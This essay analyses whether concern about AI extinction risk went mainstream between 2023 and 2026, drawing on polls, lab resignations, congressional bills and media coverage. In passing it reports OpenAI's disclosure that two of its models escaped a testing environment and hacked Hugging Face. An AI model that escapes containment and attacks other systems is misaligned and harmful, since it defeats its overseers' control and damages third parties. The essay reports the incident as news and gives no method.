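The share of conservatives who are worried is about the same as in 2023, which is reassuring for someone nervous about speaking up. But if conservatives come to associate the worry with the other side, even those who privately share it may be slower to agree.

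### How high people rank it

The clearest measure of how much the issue matters to voters comes from The Argument, an online magazine, which polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

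That leaves only about 2 percent of voters who both thought extinction from AI was likely and put AI in their top two issues, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. Given the rounding, there may be no difference between the groups. Expecting AI to cause extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated AI as a leading political issue.

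Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls failed to show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. He may be right, but some of the 27 percent may have answered "likely" without much conviction, like the people who told YouGov they were concerned about aliens. Voters who are struggling to pay the rent are also unlikely to use one of their two choices on AI.

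Extinction ranks low even among the public's worries about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18 percent of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 45 percent for job losses and 63 percent for deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio). Allaham and colleagues found a similar balance in press coverage, with jobs and deception far ahead of extinction, though editors may be responding to readers' concerns as much as shaping them.

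Holly Elmore is much more optimistic about salience in *Overton window shift amnesia*. Elmore organises PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and recalls AI safety experts telling her in 2023 that the public might favour a pause but didn't care enough for it to matter. Barely three years later, she writes, Americans rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns. She cites no poll for this. Her claim could be true without contradicting The Argument's result, because abortion and guns may also be top issues for very few voters, in which case AI could outrank both and still not be a priority.

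The Argument's poll predates the September news, so its 6 percent may be out of date. An AP-NORC poll published in October is weaker evidence of a big rise than it first appears. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many thought the same about protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. Respondents could call every goal important, so their answers don't show what they would give up for any of them.

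AI was also becoming an election issue through data centres, which had become prominent in major races before the November midterms. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks that run on the interstate day and night.

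## Did the shift last?

Akash Wasil forecast that AI risk would keep becoming more mainstream, but he gave no date and no way to measure it. Whether he was right depends on whether it is attention, acceptability or influence on policy that has to last. A subject can lose attention and still be respectable. Newspapers seldom write about asteroid strikes, for example, but few readers would think an astronomer odd for mentioning one.

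Attention to the risk of extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, seems to have faded during 2024 and 2025, and returned in 2026 much stronger than before. People probably remained about as free to voice the worry throughout, though there is less evidence for that. Legislation has lagged far behind. Wasil doesn't appear to have published a later assessment of his forecast.

### The weeks after the post

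The pause letter came out on 29 March 2023, six days after the post. By that morning more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). Their concerns ranged from disinformation and lost jobs to catastrophes that sounded like science fiction, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). So neither a signature nor an entry in Wasil's catalogue necessarily meant that someone feared extinction.

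LessWrong users collected what followed in an open thread called *Widening Overton Window*. Besides the letter and Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, they listed his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, remarks by several members of Congress, and a White House press conference at which a Fox News reporter asked what the president was doing about existential risk from AI. On another podcast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took questions about the letter and long-term risk.

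Several commenters in the thread doubted that the opening would last. One remembered the first months of Covid-19 as a hopeful time, when decent arguments changed people's minds, before the subject became politicised. Another feared that Congress would pass something useless and that everyone would forget the issue "once the shock-value of GPT wears off". For the next two years, their predictions looked more accurate than Wasil's.

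The coverage hadn't peaked yet, though. In June, TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* mentions the cover while criticizing overblown reporting.

In September, Max Tegmark, who helped lead the effort behind the letter, told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting that conversation. He pointed to Senate hearings and to politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject. Meanwhile, Albergotti noted, companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster.

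Tegmark is not a neutral judge, and the goal he described afterwards is much easier to meet than the letter's request. ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have led to the hearings without any letter. But if he is right about the politicians, the letter did for some of them roughly what Wasil hoped his list would do for his readers. Tegmark also wanted an agency that would approve AI systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but senators were still proposing one three years later.

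### The quiet years

In March 2026, Nate Soares appeared on *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. According to its introduction, more than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and the "godfathers" of AI travelled the world warning of extinction, but then people began using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties, and "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Four months later, Leong (2026) agreed in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the opening after ChatGPT's launch had not lasted.

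Neither the podcast nor Chris Leong counted articles or speeches, and both had a reason to see a gap. The podcast needed an interesting way to introduce its guest, and Leong was urging effective altruists to act quickly, before the next opportunity passed.

Events in 2024 and 2025 give their impression some support. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and late that year YouGov recorded its lowest level of worry about extinction. In 2025 the White House's AI adviser said "We've got to let the private sector cook", which Elmore describes as utterly typical of him. He also helped design a plan to stop states from regulating AI.

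But Senator Ted Cruz, who fought for the plan in Congress, lost by 99 votes to 1, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Mitt Romney, then a senator, had written an AI safety bill in 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with endorsements from people outside the field. These events would be hard to explain if the subject had become unmentionable again, so it is more likely that people had lost interest in discussing it.

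### The return in 2026

By early June the debate had picked up again. Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of new models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That month Holly Elmore wrote that the idea of a pause was "zooming through the Overton window". Romney, by then out of office, had just called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". The former White House adviser who had wanted to let the private sector work without interference shared an essay, with the caption "Yes", arguing that developers should stop immediately if the AI executives' dire warnings were true.

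Elmore says the White House's export controls on Anthropic's newest model shut off nearly all access to it, and she also counts this as a partial pause. That is a stretch, because governments restrict products for many reasons, and she doesn't say whether fear of losing control of AI was one of them here.

Her main idea is that people forget how they used to feel once the Overton window has moved. They remember themselves as a little ahead of their time and apply that memory to today's standards. She remembers almost no older adults around her supporting gay marriage in 2000, though many would now say they always had. If she is right, anyone's memory, including her own, of how strange AI risk sounded in 2023 is poor evidence. Wasil's post is useful because he recorded his readers' nervousness at the time.

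In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Leong thought the incident had "blown the Overton Window right open". A commenter on Leong's post, apparently not thinking of Wasil's test of fame, wrote that this was "the first AI development that my Mum had heard of".

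More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a statement asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the number as about 1,337, probably because he counted later.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers who saw the danger kept going, he thought, because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that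 "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger kept his job while saying this, at least at first, which is more directly relevant to Wasil's question than any view count. Later that month Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said under his own name that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But many people in their field share the worry, so they may have risked less than an accountant or a civil servant would.

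### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations by safety researchers.

| Who | When | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | over 100 million within days |

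Two reports support the Coxon figure. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, gave 104 million views the day after the post, and The News International also reported more than 100 million. But Lichtenberg wrongly turns the views into "over 100 million accounts", since one person can view a post many times. Sharma's post reached far fewer people than Leike's had nearly two years earlier, which counts against the idea that the subject was gradually becoming more mainstream.

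Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the jump. The first is anger at data centres, which were barely a political issue in 2023. By September 2026, at least 71 percent of Americans in two polls opposed having one built nearby, and local opposition had blocked or delayed about 75 projects in the first quarter alone. People who already resented the industry were presumably more willing to believe the worst about it.

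I doubt this explains much by itself. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March, and Sharma's warning reached only about a million views even though it came as that anger was building. A commenter on Leong's post also described Reddit users who hated data centres but called anyone who believed the Hugging Face story a shill for AI marketing. These users disbelieved the warnings partly because they disliked the industry.

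The second explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it and others hear it more often too. A chance event, such as an influential account sharing a post early, can start the process. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. The explanation also accounts for why similar warnings could get such different amounts of attention, but it fits almost any viral post and doesn't explain why the cascade started in September.

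Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that conditions weren't right for earlier warnings to catch on, and that the Hugging Face incident and an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics had changed this by September. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, but offers no direct evidence. He thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

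This seems the best of the three explanations, mainly because it includes events between February and September. Hubinger's reply probably mattered too. He was in charge of the problem, so his agreement was harder for readers to dismiss than the views of a departing employee, who could seem disgruntled.

### What politicians did

In 2023 a reader of Wasil's post couldn't name a US policymaker who had discussed existential risk from AI. Within about two days of the resignation, Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senators from both parties were competing to respond. IAPP reported that Cruz, his fellow Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a safety bill largely because of Coxon. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026)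 described the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their own bill.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went furthest. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Still, two members of Congress had written the extinction scenario into a bill, while the drafters of SB 1047 had thought it wiser to play it down.

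The rush produced little. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) found in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the main bills to move. The News International had described Cruz as a co-sponsor of a new bill with Klobuchar and Thune, but on 29 September Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement". Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the November elections.

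The president was also against it. On 21 September Trump insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported. The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology instead of reining it in, and that US documents would now call it "super intelligence" (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). By October he was describing anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as the enemy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*. Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, describes him still praising the riches that AI would bring after his party's losses in the midterms.

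States had done more. In September Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Fortune lists him among the possible presidential candidates hurrying to show they took AI seriously. He may have become more worried about the risk, or he may only think that voters have, but Wasil's forecast could come true either way.

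### Was the attention welcome?

Some of the earliest objections came from Wasil's own readers. The reader who feared that bad news would drown out progress on alignment thought humanity would almost certainly come through, and that developers could safely go faster. Another reader answered that nobody could present the survey's 10 percent risk of catastrophe as good news, even if the figure had once been higher. The reader who disliked the turn towards fear imagined governments banning open-source models and OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI deciding to stop at GPT-4. That reader compared this to the way opponents had killed off nuclear power. Someone replied that steady progress on alignment isn't enough if the research needs until 2042 and human-level AI arrives in 2037. So far such a halt has not come close to happening, and OpenAI has released models much stronger than GPT-4.

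A more common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes. Nancy Jecker and other ethicists argued this in the Journal of Medical Ethics, and said it also crowds out discussion of AI's benefits (University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*). Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the distraction serves the companies. He compares them to tobacco firms, which asked for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared. He argues that AI executives talk up future dangers so that present ones look small and only they seem able to control the technology. His evidence is mostly about timing. Musk and other executives called for a pause while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them paused. In September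 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

This plausibly explains how companies benefited, but it explains less well why people worry. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and that executives more probably noticed that the story worked. The press counts by Allaham and colleagues also show little sign of the distraction, since extinction came far behind jobs and deception. And if the executives wanted to avoid regulation, the strategy had backfired by September 2026, when Sanders was citing the same danger as a reason to ban what they hoped to build.

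In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in Prospect, Ball objects to how journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger. In Ball's view, the journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly asked where the claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball says the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

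Ball's own examples don't fit his explanation well, since they include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Freethink, which is just as critical of the coverage, traces it to the rationalist and effective altruist communities instead. But Ball's point about deference is still a problem for Wasil's advice. Citing famous people may make a speaker look less odd, but it gives the listener no reason to think the claim is true.

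Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He objects to the uproar because he fears it leaves little room for this position and lets people who want to speed up AI dismiss every safety measure as the product of mass delusion. A reader replied that the Hugging Face hack had already shown a substantial risk of losing control, without any of the future advances that Lambert doubts.

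In 2023, some people who worried about AI risk feared that the publicity had come too soon. If dangerous AI was still decades away, the public would spend years enjoying useful products and putting up with ordinary harms while no catastrophe came. By about 2028 the warnings would look silly, perhaps just as the real danger was approaching. Others answered that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the subject had gone away. Sceptics replied that impressive and apparently harmless products would make the warnings look worse.

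Both sides were partly right. People seemed to lose interest as AI became familiar, much as the pessimists expected. But the interest came back within about three years, when AI systems began doing alarming things, and Hinton and Yudkowsky don't seem to have lost their audience over their earlier warnings. People giving warnings in 2026 also risk losing their audience, and some of their warnings come with dates. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If Hubinger's estimate is only slightly above 10 percent, even he thinks humanity will most likely still be here in 2036, and many people will take its survival as proof that he was wrong.
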